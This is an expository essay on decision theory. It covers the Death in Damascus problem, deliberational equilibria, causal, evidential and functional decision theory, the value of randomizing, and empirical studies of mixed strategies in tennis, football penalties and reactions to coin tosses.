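Skyrms also modelled how a person might arrive at such a mixture by thinking. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can ignore what she expects herself to do, because taking both boxes looks better to her whatever the being predicted. But the traveller has to consider it, because how likely she thinks Death is to be in a city depends on how likely she thinks she is to go there. Skyrms therefore treated deliberation as a series of adjustments to a person's beliefs about her own choice. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later built on his model.

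Take the starting point that Soares and Levinstein use, a traveller who is 90 per cent sure she will stay. Since Death rarely errs, she is about 90 per cent sure that he is in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 and leaving $900. Skyrms values her present state of indecision as an average of the two, weighted by her own probabilities:

0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $900 = $180.

Leaving beats that by $720. But she shouldn't pack at once, because finding that she favours leaving is evidence that she will leave, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. She becomes more confident, but not certain, that she will leave, and then recalculates.

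Skyrms suggested several rules for the size of the step. One that Harper reports can be written as

new probability = (k × old probability + advantage) ÷ (k + sum of all advantages).

An option's advantage is the amount by which it beats the present state, or zero if it doesn't. The number k measures caution, and a larger k means smaller steps. With k at 1,000, her probability of leaving becomes

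(1,000 × 0.1 + 720) ÷ (1,000 + 720) ≈ 0.477.

She is now only 52.3 per cent sure that she will stay and that Death is in Damascus. Staying is worth about $477 and leaving about $523, so leaving still looks better, but by much less. The next two rounds raise her probability of leaving to 0.489 and then 0.495, and it continues towards ½. At ½ both cities are worth $500, so she has no reason to adjust further. This is a deliberational equilibrium. Soares and Levinstein charge $1 for the trip to Aleppo, which moves the equilibrium to a 0.5005 probability of staying.

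Adding Ahmed's coin as a third option does not change the result. At equilibrium, all options with positive probability must be equally good. The coin is always worse than one of the cities, so, as Lu points out, its probability falls to zero.

Arntzenius and Joyce disagree about why a person should go through this process, and Plommer (2015) contrasts their reasons in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*. For Arntzenius, a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision. Joyce appeals to consistency of belief. The traveller thinks of herself as someone who does what has the highest expected value, so she cannot also be 90 per cent sure that she will take the option she rates lower. Her calculations are evidence she already has about what she will do, and she should use it.

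They also disagree about what she should do once her beliefs have settled. Harper allows only the even mixture. Joyce allows either city, or a coin of any bias, since all have the same expected value by then. Arntzenius thinks decision theory determines only what she should believe about her choice, not which choice she should make. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* raises the related objection that, since every policy looks equally attractive at the even split, CDT needs a special rule to make her stop there and carry out the even mixture.

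Some philosophers hoped that deliberation might reconcile CDT with EDT. If a person knows how her reasoning is going, her final choice may give her no further evidence about the prediction, and the two theories would then agree. Simon Huttegger developed this idea with Skyrms's model. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that reconciling the theories takes more questionable assumptions in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where deliberation ends depends on how the adjustments work.

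### Indecision as a free coin

A traveller who is exactly balanced between two cities still ends up in one of them. Harper argues that if she has to act, or acts on a whim, she will go to each with probability ½, having reasoned herself "into becoming a chance device". Causal decision theorists can therefore reply to Ahmed that she can already randomize without a coin, so she would be foolish to pay a dollar for one. Lu adds that she could also toss the money she would have paid.

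The reply works only if Death can't predict the coin in her head, and Harper says openly that he assumes this. Ahmed assumes the opposite. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, went through the possibilities:

| Death can foresee | The undecided causal theorist | The evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| neither device | survives half the time for free | pays and survives half the time |
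| only the bought coin | survives half the time for free | picks a city and dies |
| only how indecision ends | dies | pays and survives half the time |
| both | dies | dies |

On this count, CDT does better in the first two rows and EDT does better in the third, so Schwarz thinks the story is as much a problem for EDT as for CDT. But the scores in the first two rows seem unfair to the evidential theorist. If indecision really is a free device that Death can't predict, she can include it among her options and would choose it too.

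Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision in Ahmed's case (the third row). Skyrms valued the undecided state at $500, the average of the two cities. But an undecided traveller is certain to die if Death can foresee how her indecision will end, so the state is then worth $0. She doesn't know which city she will end up in, so she doesn't know where Death is either. As far as she knows, a firm decision for either city has a 50% chance of saving her. Each city is therefore worth $500, and the bought coin is worth $499. All three look better than staying undecided, so the even split is no longer stable.

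She has no other resting point. If she leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better, and if she leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better. If she is sure she will buy the coin, she expects to do a dollar better by going straight to a city. So CDT, as Schwarz understands it, permits no decision and no state of indecision.

Schwarz finds this awkward but thinks it fits some intuitions. Suppose you must give up both arms to get the coin. An evidential decision theorist may still accept, since half a chance of living can be worth that much to her. But if you are confident that you will buy the coin, you are also confident that Death has had to guess, so you could walk to Aleppo without it and have the same chance of survival with both arms. He suspects that people favour the coin because they see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be. If none is, that argument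 for the coin fails. He also mentions a fallback rule that ranks the unstable states by how good each looks to someone in it, and deciding to buy the coin ranks first.

The difficulty doesn't depend on a coin being for sale. *Decision problems without equilibria*, a 2021 post by Schwarz, describes a case in which Death foresees firm decisions 60 per cent of the time and the outcome of indecision every time. A traveller has a 40 per cent chance of surviving if she picks a city and none if she dithers. Neither city is a ratifiable choice, though picking either seems better than dithering. Schwarz lists several responses, including that every choice is irrational, that decision theory can't guide her choice, and that ratifiability is too strict a requirement in such cases. He isn't sure which is right.

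A commenter on the post replied that the equilibrium still exists. If indecision is a third option that always leads to death, the calculation gives it probability zero and each city probability ½. But a person with those probabilities is undecided, so the theory would both require indecision and forbid it. To avoid this contradiction, the commenter said that indecision is never an option. Schwarz agreed that it isn't a further option, but argued that any theory that recommends indecision has to account for its consequences, including exploitation by a predictor.

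### Why the average can mislead

Plommer makes the same point about mixed decisions in general, starting from a bet about pets. You have adopted two brothers, Tom and Tim, and the shelter tossed a fair coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. You and a friend bet $100 on Tim's species. Betting on either "cat" or "dog" is fair. Your friend then proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You are certain to lose under this rule, although averaging the two fair bets gives a value of zero. The average is misleading because what selects your bet is correlated with what decides who wins.

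A mixed decision against a good enough predictor has the same flaw. In Plommer's main example, a game-show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects you to leave, and taking box A brings a further $10. Deliberation by Arntzenius's method settles on taking box A with probability 11/20, and the averaging formula values that mixture at $55. But the formula requires that the host can't foresee which box you will finally take. This host can, so you never get the $100, and the mixture is worth 11/20 × $10, or $5.50.

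For a predictor who foresees the final act, the right value of a mixture M that selects A with probability p and B otherwise is

U_M(M) = p × U_A(A) + (1 − p) × U_B(B).

A mixture is valued using the value each act has for someone who knows she is doing it. In Death in Damascus both of those values are about $0, so every mixture is worth about $0. But once a traveller has adopted a mixture, at least one of the cities is worth $500 or more to her. She will then want to drop the mixture, so no mixture is ratifiable. Plommer proves this for any choice between two unratifiable acts, provided each act is equally good evidence about the state of the world whether it is chosen directly or through a mixture.

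The proof doesn't apply to a predictor who foresees only the probabilities, and Harper's even mixture is ratifiable against such a predictor. Plommer thinks that Death can't be that kind of predictor, because anyone could then cheat him half the time and the story would lose its point. The proof also doesn't apply to Ahmed's coin, since Ahmed stipulates that Death can't foresee how it lands. So the objection rules out the free substitute for a coin, but buying a coin still has its advantage.

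Plommer keeps Joyce's account of what a person should believe at the end of deliberation, but acting on it is harder. When the traveller notices that she is saddling the camel, she will become more confident that she is going to Aleppo and will want to stop. Either her beliefs stay balanced until it is too late to turn back, which Plommer finds implausible, or she goes through with a choice she now thinks is worse.

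### Two penalty kicks

Lu defends CDT differently, by asking how Death could have the power that Ahmed gives him. If Death fits statistical models to the traveller's past, her old habits are a poor guide, because nothing in her past resembles an appointment with Death. If he simulates her reasoning, with the same beliefs, desires and starting probabilities, the simulation reaches the even split and stops there, since nothing in her reasoning favours one city. Lu concludes that it is hard to see how she could coherently believe that Death foresees her unaided choice but not the coin.

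This assumes too quickly that nobody can predict what the traveller can't. Soares and Levinstein describe the device in her head as pseudo-random. She sees no pattern in its output, but Death knows what it will be. If some fixed process in her brain breaks the tie, a simulation that includes the process will break it the same way. Death also doesn't need extraordinary powers for the theories to conflict. If the coin costs $1, an evidential decision theorist buys it whenever Death is right more than 50.1 per cent of the time, and a causal decision theorist still refuses.

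Even if Death has the power, Lu thinks that refusing the coin is correct, and compares two penalty kicks to show why. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99 per cent of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker can press a button that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. The first goalkeeper reads the kicker's muscles and face as the kick is taken. The kicker should press the button here, and a causal decision theorist agrees, because pressing it changes what the goalkeeper can see. The second goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu hopes that readers will see no point in pressing the button in this case, since the choice has already been made. Death has also already chosen, so Lu thinks that people who want to buy the coin are mistakenly imagining the first goalkeeper.

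The distinction is real, but an evidential decision theorist will not share Lu's intuition about the second kick. If the goalkeeper can predict ordinary kicks but not what the gadget will do, players who press the button will score about half the time, and players who don't will score about one time in a hundred. Anyone who thinks these rates should guide the kicker will press the button with either goalkeeper. Lu concedes that followers of CDT would do badly if the story is coherent and they have no free way to randomize, but blames their circumstances rather than their choices.

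### A different account of what depends on the choice

Soares and Levinstein think the bad results come from CDT's view of what depends on a choice. They propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. In their view, a good predictor has to run something very close to your procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the output "take only box B" also appears in the being's forecast, so a functional decision theorist takes only that box.

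In the coin case, she compares three possible outputs of her procedure. If it gives "stay", so does Death's model of it, and she dies in Damascus. If it gives "leave", she dies in Aleppo. If it gives "buy the coin", Death foresees the purchase but still has to guess the city. That output is worth $499, so she buys the coin.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses Death in Damascus to show an oddity in the causal calculation. A causal decision theorist named Carl settles at the equilibrium and never believes he can escape, because he knows Death will be wherever he is. Yet when he calculates the value of staying, he treats Death's location as independent of his own and gives himself about an even chance of survival. Demski's side bets on survival, which cost the traveller half a unit, exploit this gap. Causal decision theorists answer that the calculation concerns what would happen if only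 the traveller's location changed. In that sense, when Carl dies in Aleppo, he would have lived had he stayed in Damascus.

Soares and Levinstein give another case to show that the dispute goes beyond coins. The traveller can now also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death finds her there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Dying on Olympus therefore leaves her $500 ahead, while surviving there leaves her $1 behind. Wherever Death is, either city would have been better for her than Olympus, so no standard version of CDT permits the climb. A traveller who follows CDT goes to one of the cities and gets $0. Followers of EDT and FDT expect Death to be wherever they go, so they climb and get $500.

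EDT and FDT agree about Olympus and about the coin, but they can disagree when a choice is correlated with something the decision procedure does not affect. Suppose a woman hears that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. After she gets the letter, paying is strong evidence that her house is sound, so an evidential decision theorist pays. A functional decision theorist reasons that her procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites, so she keeps her money. She does buy the coin against Death, because his forecast depends on her procedure, whereas an evidential decision theorist would buy it because of the correlation alone.

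Soares and Levinstein acknowledge a difficulty with this account. To use FDT, a person must work out what would be true if a mathematical function gave a different output than it actually does, and there is no complete theory of how to do that. She also needs to know when two procedures are similar enough to count as linked. Soares and Levinstein consider the answers clear in the cases they discuss. In Ahmed's story, the answers are clear only if we assume that Death predicts her by modelling how she decides.

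### What each theory does with a coin

Philosophers disagree about what "orthodox CDT" means. Schwarz objects to using the name for the rule of acting on the beliefs you held before deliberating, a view he has never seen anyone defend. A commenter on his work uses it for the rule that an option is permissible at a time if it has the highest expected value by your beliefs at that time. Neither rule gives a coin any value of its own. If nobody reacts to the toss itself, a causal decision theorist may use a coin only to choose between acts that tie for best, and only if tossing it has no drawback. Deliberation as Joyce describes it ends in such a tie, so he permits a toss but never requires one.

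Ratificationists need the coin more than anyone else. In Death in Damascus, their rule permits only deciding by the toss of a free coin that Death can't predict. If the coin costs a dollar, or if Death can predict the toss, the rule permits nothing.

Followers of EDT and FDT treat a coin as one more option and rank it by what they expect from using it. When the other party's act has no connection with their choice, as with the weather and Zollman's air traveller, the coin's expected value is just the average of the options it picks between, so they too use one only in a tie. Against Death they will pay for a coin. If none is on sale, they find the two cities equally bad and go to either.

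## Deciding too fast to use a coin

The traveller who buys a coin to escape Death has time to toss it, but someone who must act within a second or two may not. Sometimes the moment for choosing passes before the coin would land. At other times the player can still use the coin, but doing so makes her act late or look away from something she should be watching.

Christiano's rock-paper-scissors bet gives a way to put a dollar value on both effects. On average, a player gains $0.33 a round by rolling a die, gets nothing by declining the bet, and loses $0.20 by following her habits. The die is therefore worth up to $0.33 to someone who would otherwise decline, and up to $0.53 to someone who would otherwise play predictably. If the delay from rolling is as bad as losing $0.40, both players should decline. Rolling would cut the predictable player's loss from $0.20 to about $0.07, counting the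 delay, but she would lose nothing by declining.

A follower of CDT is in the predictable player's position, because she always accepts the bet. She has the most to gain from the die but would pay nothing for it, just as she wouldn't pay for the coin against Death. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $0.33 and decline if the die cost more.

### When randomizing costs both players something

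Deducting points for randomizing can leave a game without an equilibrium. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player picks a computer program to play for her. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each player's score is then reduced by her program's complexity, which is 1 if the program always makes the same throw and 2 if it randomizes.

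Suppose both programs randomize evenly. Each player averages 0 from the throws and ends up with −2 after the deduction for randomizing. A program that always throws rock also averages 0 against an evenly randomizing opponent, but its deduction is only 1, so each player would switch to a fixed throw. The same argument works against any mixture, because always playing the best throw in it earns at least as much before the deduction, and the deduction is smaller. So nobody randomizes in equilibrium. But two fixed throws are not an equilibrium either, because a player who isn't winning would change hers.

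The argument works however small the extra charge for mixing is. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, as in matching pennies, a player has no reason to abandon the even mixture. If mixing costs even a cent more than a fixed throw, she has a reason to stop mixing, but then she becomes predictable and her opponent can beat her every time.

When the penalty for randomizing is small, the game still has an approximate equilibrium. If randomizing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 compared with a fixed throw, and both players randomize evenly, neither can gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass argue that players may well stay in such an equilibrium, since changing strategy takes effort too. They also prove that, under natural conditions, an exact equilibrium exists whenever randomizing carries no penalty.

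Their second version of the game is more like a deadline. Only the first 10,000 steps of computation are free, and the only random device is a fair coin. A fixed number of tosses can't give each move a probability of exactly one third, because T tosses have 2ᵀ equally likely results and no power of 2 is divisible by 3. A player can toss twice and throw rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. On two tails she starts again. If she runs out of time, she has to throw something, say rock.

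With 10,000 tosses the resulting bias towards rock is negligible, but in a real hurry it is large. Suppose Christiano's opponent knows the procedure and always throws paper. A player with time for only two tosses throws rock half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, so on average she gets

¼ × $6 − ½ × $5 = −$1.

With time for four tosses she breaks even, and with time for six she gains $0.25. If she tosses before accepting the bet and declines when she gets two tails, she needs only two tosses to average $0.25 a round, whatever the opponent throws.

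### Randomizing in the head

A player with no time for a coin can try to make a random choice in her head. Psychologists study this by asking people to produce long random sequences. Lancaster University's *Random generation performance* reproduces the usual instructions. The participant imagines a hat containing slips of paper numbered 1 to 10. In her mind she draws a slip, then she reads out the number, puts the slip back, shakes the hat and draws again.

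In 1966 the psychologist Alan Baddeley reported that such sequences became systematically more patterned as people had less time for each choice. He later took this as evidence that random choices draw on a mental system of limited capacity, the "central executive" of working memory. *Random number generation as an index of controlled processing*, by Jahanshahi, Saleem and Ho, also reports that people did worse at a faster pace.

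Two studies from 1998 differ on whether haste does the same harm when people press keys as when they speak. In *Random generation and the executive control of working memory*, Baddeley, Emslie and colleagues (1998) found that sequences became more redundant at higher speeds in both tasks. In the four experiments of *On random generation and the central executive of working memory*, Towse (1998) found that speed and the number of options strongly affected spoken numbers but not key presses. Towse attributed much of the difficulty of speaking to the need to keep the possible numbers in mind.

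The disagreement matters for real decisions because choosing a side of a goal seems more like pressing a key than calling out a number. If Towse is right, haste may do little harm when the options are few and visible. But people also avoided repeating themselves throughout his experiments, and an opponent can exploit that habit by expecting a different choice from last time.

In an experiment that Barry O'Neill published in 1987, the subjects played against each other, whereas nobody was trying to exploit the participants in these tasks. Twenty-five pairs each played 105 rounds of a card game, and the winner of each round got a nickel. In equilibrium, each player plays a joker 40 per cent of the time and each of three number cards 20 per cent of the time. Walker and Wooders reanalysed the results in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) and tested whether each subject had played jokers and other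 cards in a random order. Fifteen of the 50 subjects failed the test, when two or three would be expected to fail by chance. Thirteen of the 15 had switched too often.

### Tennis serves

O'Neill's subjects had little practice and little money at stake. Professional tennis players have plenty of both. Walker and Wooders therefore studied 3,026 first serves from ten important men's matches. In their model, the server aims to the receiver's left or right while the receiver guesses a side. They give illustrative chances that the server wins the point:

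| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

If a receiver guesses left two times in three, the server wins 65 per cent of the time whether the serve goes left or right. So if receivers mix as the equilibrium requires, servers should win equally often with either serve. Successive serves should also be independent, since a receiver could exploit any pattern.

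Each match provided four series of serves, one for each server on each side of the court. The win rates for left and right serves differed significantly in only one of the 40 series, though chance alone would produce about two such differences. Serve directions failed the test of independence in five series, and the test on all 40 together clearly rejected independence (p = 0.001), because the servers switched between left and right too often.

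A real difference in win rates can easily go undetected in a series of 70 or 80 serves. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) points out that the two rates differed by at least 5 per cent in 29 of the 40 series. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used far more data, with 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches, recorded by a ball-tracking system. On first serves from the right side of the court, men won 65.0 per cent of points when serving to the left and 64.7 per cent when serving to the right. Gauriot and colleagues' test of equal win rates includes a random step, so they ran it 10,000 times. For men's first serves, it rejected equality in only one run.

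For women's first serves, the test rejected equality in about 45 per cent of runs. The departures from equality came from matches with lower-ranked receivers, and the test did not come close to rejecting equality for highly ranked receivers.

These win rates are mainly evidence about the receiver, because her guessing makes the server's two options equally good. She also has less time to decide than the server. In men's tennis, 0.45 seconds pass between the serve and the first bounce. The men's results suggest that receivers divide their guesses between the two sides in about the right proportions. They don't show that each guess is random, because the data don't include the guesses.

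Tennis servers have time to think between points, but Gauriot and colleagues found that they still switch sides too often. The average correlation between one first serve and the next was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women, where independent serves would average about zero. If a player who uses both sides equally often has just served to the right, they estimate that the next serve will also go right with probability 0.418 for a man and 0.341 for a woman. A receiver who always expected a switch would be correct about 58 per cent of the time against the man and 66 per cent against the woman. Either success rate would be enough for the seller in the Adversarial Offer. Higher-ranked men switched less predictably than lower-ranked men, but rank made no clear difference among women.

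Frequent switching may not always be a mistake in tennis. A serve might work less well the more often the receiver has seen it, so it could make sense to vary serves or save the best ones. *Minimax Under Pressure* looks for such saving among ten leading male servers from 2010 to 2015. It sorts serves into three directions instead of two and separates "pressure" points, such as those where the server is close to losing his service game. The win rates looked as equal as they had to Walker and Wooders when all points were pooled, but differed significantly once pressure points were separated. Players used their best serves more often under pressure.

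In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe's serves looked unpredictable overall but were easy to predict on the points that mattered most. From the left side of the court, he served down the middle, to Björn Borg's forehand, about half the time. At 30–40, when he was one point from losing his service game, he did so only 20 per cent of the time. Late in the match, Borg was moving across to cover his backhand before McEnroe had served.

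### Penalties, pitches and passes

Penalty takers do better at making their choices independent of earlier ones. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that football players scored at statistically identical rates whichever choice they made, and that their successive choices were independent. Gauriot and colleagues report that Palacios-Huerta had data on 1,417 kicks and studied 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30. Only two of the kickers had significantly different scoring rates to the two sides. Gauriot and colleagues also point out a weakness in his analysis, which treated a player's kicks as repetitions of one game although the player usually faced a different goalkeeper each time.

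*Data*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, reduces his results to two directions. A kick to the left scores 58 per cent of the time if the goalkeeper also goes left and 95 per cent if he goes right. A kick to the right scores 70 per cent if he goes right and 93 per cent if he goes left. A player who kicks left about 38 per cent of the time scores on about 80 per cent of kicks whichever way the goalkeeper dives. If the goalkeeper could foresee every kick, the player, who can't decline to play, could do no better than kick right and score 70 per cent of the time. Being unpredictable therefore adds about ten goals in every hundred penalties.

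The time between choices may explain why penalty takers pass a test that servers fail. A server chooses again while the last serve is fresh in his mind, so he may feel a strong urge to avoid repeating it. A penalty taker may wait weeks and then face a different goalkeeper. None of these studies tests this explanation.

Professionals fall into predictable patterns even when they have time to plan, so haste can't be the only cause. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 choices between running and passing in American football. Pitchers seemed to throw too many fastballs, football teams seemed to pass too little, and both switched too often between choices. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimate that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year and a football team more than half a game.

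However, Halpern and Pass argue that a choice can fail some statistical tests and still be safe, as long as it looks random to an opponent who will put limited effort into predicting it. A tennis receiver may be too busy watching the ball to count the server's switches. When both players are in a hurry, each is worse at choosing randomly but also worse at predicting the other. A buyer who must decide in a second doesn't get this advantage against the seller of boxes, because she made her prediction the day before.

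### Rolling the die beforehand

A player who expects to be in a hurry can prepare her random choices in advance. She might decide to throw rock if the second hand of her watch is in the first third of the minute, paper if it is in the second, and scissors if it is in the last. This works if her opponent can't tell where the hand will be when she looks, but fails if he has a watch set to the same time and can choose when to call for a throw. To choose between two options, she could use odd and even seconds, which are harder for him to time, but she would have to look more closely to read them. Neither method would help someone returning a serve, because even a glance at a watch takes too long.

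Recalling a random choice from a memorized list takes less time than flipping a coin. A penalty taker can choose his side in the dressing room, using a random device set to the right odds, so that he has nothing to decide at the penalty spot. He still has to avoid revealing the choice in his run-up. Someone who expects to play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors can roll a die 20 times at home and memorize the results in order.

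The list of die rolls has to be as long as the game. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), equilibrium play in a repeated two-player zero-sum game requires an amount of randomness that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors require about as much randomness as 158 fair coin tosses. If a player starts her list again after 20 rounds, an opponent who remembers the first run can predict her moves. If he has seen the list, he can predict every move from the start. At Christiano's stakes, he would win $5 from her every round while she believed that her die rolls were protecting her.

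Unforeseen decisions are harder to prepare for. A player can memorize a string of random digits before she knows what she will use them for, but she must still match digits to options when the decision arrives. If she recalls the digit before she settles the match, her habits can influence the result. She also has to notice, within a second or two, that someone may be predicting her choice.

The decision theories disagree about when preparation is worthwhile. Suppose the buyer in the Adversarial Offer can secretly toss a coin, memorize the result and bind himself to follow it. Doing this before the seller makes her prediction on Sunday makes him harder to predict. That benefit is causal, so even a follower of CDT would pay for it. If he can only do it on Monday, the toss can no longer affect what is in the boxes, so a follower of CDT sees no benefit in it. An evidential decision theorist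 would still pay on Monday if the seller could not have foreseen the result, because he expects people who prepare this way to find the $3 half the time.

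## Using a coin when others see it or expect it

Tossing a coin in secret can protect a buyer, but people make many choices in front of others, who may think less of them for leaving the matter to chance. Kokotajlo argued that using a coin in front of such observers is an additional option with its own payoffs.

Suppose a manager has to hire one of two equally good applicants, Kim and Lee, and either would be worth 10 to her. If her staff learned that she had tossed a coin, they would lose confidence in her, which would lower the value of the outcome by 3. A secret toss is worth 10, the same as hiring Kim or Lee outright, but a toss in front of the staff is worth 7. The averaging formula gives 10 for both tosses because it leaves out the staff's reaction. If there is a chance d that the staff find out, the toss is worth 10 − 3d. She can get 10 for certain by picking someone without a coin,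 so even a slight risk of discovery is a reason not to toss one.

The coin may still be her best option if choosing an applicant herself also has a drawback. Suppose Kim is her cousin. If she hires Kim, the staff will suspect favouritism, and if she hires Lee, her family will quarrel with her. Either reaction lowers the value of the hire by 4, to 6. A public toss is still worth 7 if it settles both complaints, so she should toss.

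The main decision theories agree about the manager. Her staff and family react to what she does, so causal decision theory (CDT) counts their reactions like any other effect. A follower of CDT who would refuse to buy a coin to escape Death might buy one to avoid a family quarrel.

### How people react to a coin

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments on when people accept a coin toss as a way of deciding. Most of the participants were students in the Netherlands. In the first experiment, a car crash leaves a woman of 69 and a man of 32 needing intensive care, but the hospital has only one free unit. The man caused the crash, but he has more years ahead of him. Of the 61 students who judged the arguments, 59 per cent thought the two sides were equally strong. Another 58 students had to say what the doctors should do, and only 17 per cent chose to toss a coin,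 although a doctor in the story recommended it.

The same gap appeared when two patients needed one kidney. Of the students who judged the arguments, 53 per cent found them equally strong, but only 26 per cent of those who had to choose would toss a coin. The gap disappeared when two friends were choosing between a play and a concert. In that case, 42 per cent found the arguments equally strong and 52 per cent accepted the coin. A quarrel between two authors over whose name should come first fell in between, with 30 per cent accepting the coin.

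Students were more willing to leave the decision to chance when it wasn't described as a coin toss. In another experiment with the car crash, 30 per cent were willing to "toss a coin", 67 per cent to "use a random device", and 78 per cent to give both patients "an equal chance". Students also didn't think a coin was a poor random device. When Keren and Teigen asked them to compare it with a blind draw by a nurse, a randomly chosen room number and the nurse's own decision, they ranked the coin first for fairness and for randomness more often than any other method. The manager might therefore lose less of her staff's confidence by announcing that she gave both applicants an equal chance than by announcing that she tossed a coin, although both statements would describe the same toss.

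Making the patients more alike didn't by itself make a coin toss more acceptable. Students rated the toss 3.0 out of 10 for acceptability when the patients were two middle-aged women, and 3.3 when they were the original pair, the older woman and the younger man. Only students who had already read the other story rated the two cases very differently, giving the toss 5.5 for the two women and 1.7 for the original pair.

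A risk of favouritism made the coin more acceptable, as it did for the manager with a cousin among the applicants. In the kidney story, students gave the toss an average rating of 3.7 when the doctor knew neither patient and 5.5 when one patient was a distant relative of the doctor.

These students judged imaginary emergencies and had nothing at stake. Their answers suggest which tosses will offend people, but a doctor or manager can't tell from a rating out of 10 how much she would lose by tossing a coin.

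Judges have been disciplined for deciding by coin toss. Keren and Teigen report that Michigan's Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a Wayne County judge for tossing a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. A New York City judge was censured for letting a coin decide whether a man spent 20 or 30 days in jail. His critics objected to how he had chosen the sentence, not to its length, and presumably few of them would have complained if he had announced the same number of days as his own judgment. So tossing the coin was a third option for him, and a worse one than choosing either sentence himself. But judges don't always object to chance. In an 1841 case about people thrown out of an overcrowded lifeboat, an American judge faulted the accused for not having drawn lots.

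People sometimes accept chance more readily when it is harder to see. A coin toss sent Italy to the final of the 1968 European football championship after a drawn match against the Soviet Union. The organisers disliked this so much that they replaced the coin with penalty kicks, which Keren and Teigen also regard as largely a matter of luck.

A coin can also be a relief to the person who has to choose. In an earlier experiment by Jane Beattie and colleagues, people imagined dividing an estate between two sisters who both wanted the family piano. 63 per cent preferred to have an acquaintance toss a coin, and 29 per cent preferred to decide for themselves. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* cites other studies in which people were more willing to hand over a decision when the options were very similar, when they wanted to avoid blame, or when they were choosing for someone else. Such people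 have to weigh the relief against how onlookers respond.

### A seller who watches for the coin

In the Adversarial Offer, the seller loses money to a buyer who tosses a coin she can't predict, so Oesterheld and Conitzer let her watch him. She still fills the boxes beforehand according to which box she expects him to take, but she removes all the money if she sees him toss a coin.

If she always notices the toss, a buyer who tosses to choose between the boxes loses his whole dollar. If he tosses to choose between one box and buying nothing, he loses $0.50 on average. The toss causes these losses, so a causal decision theorist takes them into account and doesn't toss. He then faces the original offer, buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. An evidential decision theorist doesn't toss either, and buys nothing.

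The seller doesn't have to notice every toss. Let d be the chance that she notices one, and let P₁ and P₂ be the buyer's probabilities that B1 and B2 held money before he tossed. By CDT, a fair toss between the boxes is worth

(1 − d) × $3 × (P₁ + P₂)/2 − $1.

For any d above zero, this is less than the value of the better box. So even the smallest risk of being seen makes him choose a box himself, which is what the seller wants.

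The evidential theorist compares the toss with buying nothing. If the seller misses it, he finds the $3 at least half the time, so the toss is worth at least

(1 − d) × $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 − $1.50d.

He tosses if she notices fewer than one toss in three. If she notices one in ten, he gains at least $0.35 on average, while the causal theorist still loses $0.25.

A defender of CDT may say that the buyer could choose at random in his head, where nobody can see. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who can detect the brain activity of someone reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe", and argue that this is no less realistic than predicting the buyer's choice. But detecting brain activity takes more equipment than watching for a coin. If the seller can only watch, the buyer could toss the coin at home, but that wouldn't help if the seller had predicted he would do this.

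### A seller who expects the coin

In a second variant, the seller makes her decision before the buyer does anything. She leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will let chance choose between different acts. She doesn't need to know how his coin will land, only whether he will use one, and that may be as predictable as any of his other decisions.

Suppose her prediction is right with probability 0.75, whichever option he takes. The table shows how each option rates under CDT once he is sure he will take it.

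| He is sure he will | He believes | That is worth | He would rather |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | B2 is probably full | at most −$0.25 | buy B2 (at least $1.25) |
| buy B2 | B1 is probably full | at most −$0.25 | buy B1 (at least $1.25) |
| buy nothing | both are probably full | $0 | buy either box (at least $1.25) |
| toss between the boxes | both are probably empty | at most −$0.25 | buy nothing ($0) |

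None of the four options is ratifiable. In the original offer, a fair toss was the one ratifiable choice for a buyer who had an unpredictable coin, but here he would rather keep his dollar than toss. Tossing a biased coin, or tossing between a box and nothing, fails for the same reason. Buying nothing is better whenever a toss could lead him to pay for a box that is probably empty. But if he settles on buying nothing, he expects both boxes to be full and wants to buy one.

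An evidential theorist needs only the third column of the table. Buying nothing has the highest value there, so he does that. The new rule removes a profitable use of the coin but creates no difficulty for him.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causal theorist who doesn't require ratifiability may also escape. In the original offer he buys because he knows at least one box is full, but now both may be empty. Let z be his probability that the seller expected him to randomise. His probabilities that each box is full now add up to at least 1 − z, so the better box is guaranteed only a (1 − z)/2 chance of being full. If z is ½, that minimum is one in four, and a $3 prize may not be enough to tempt him.

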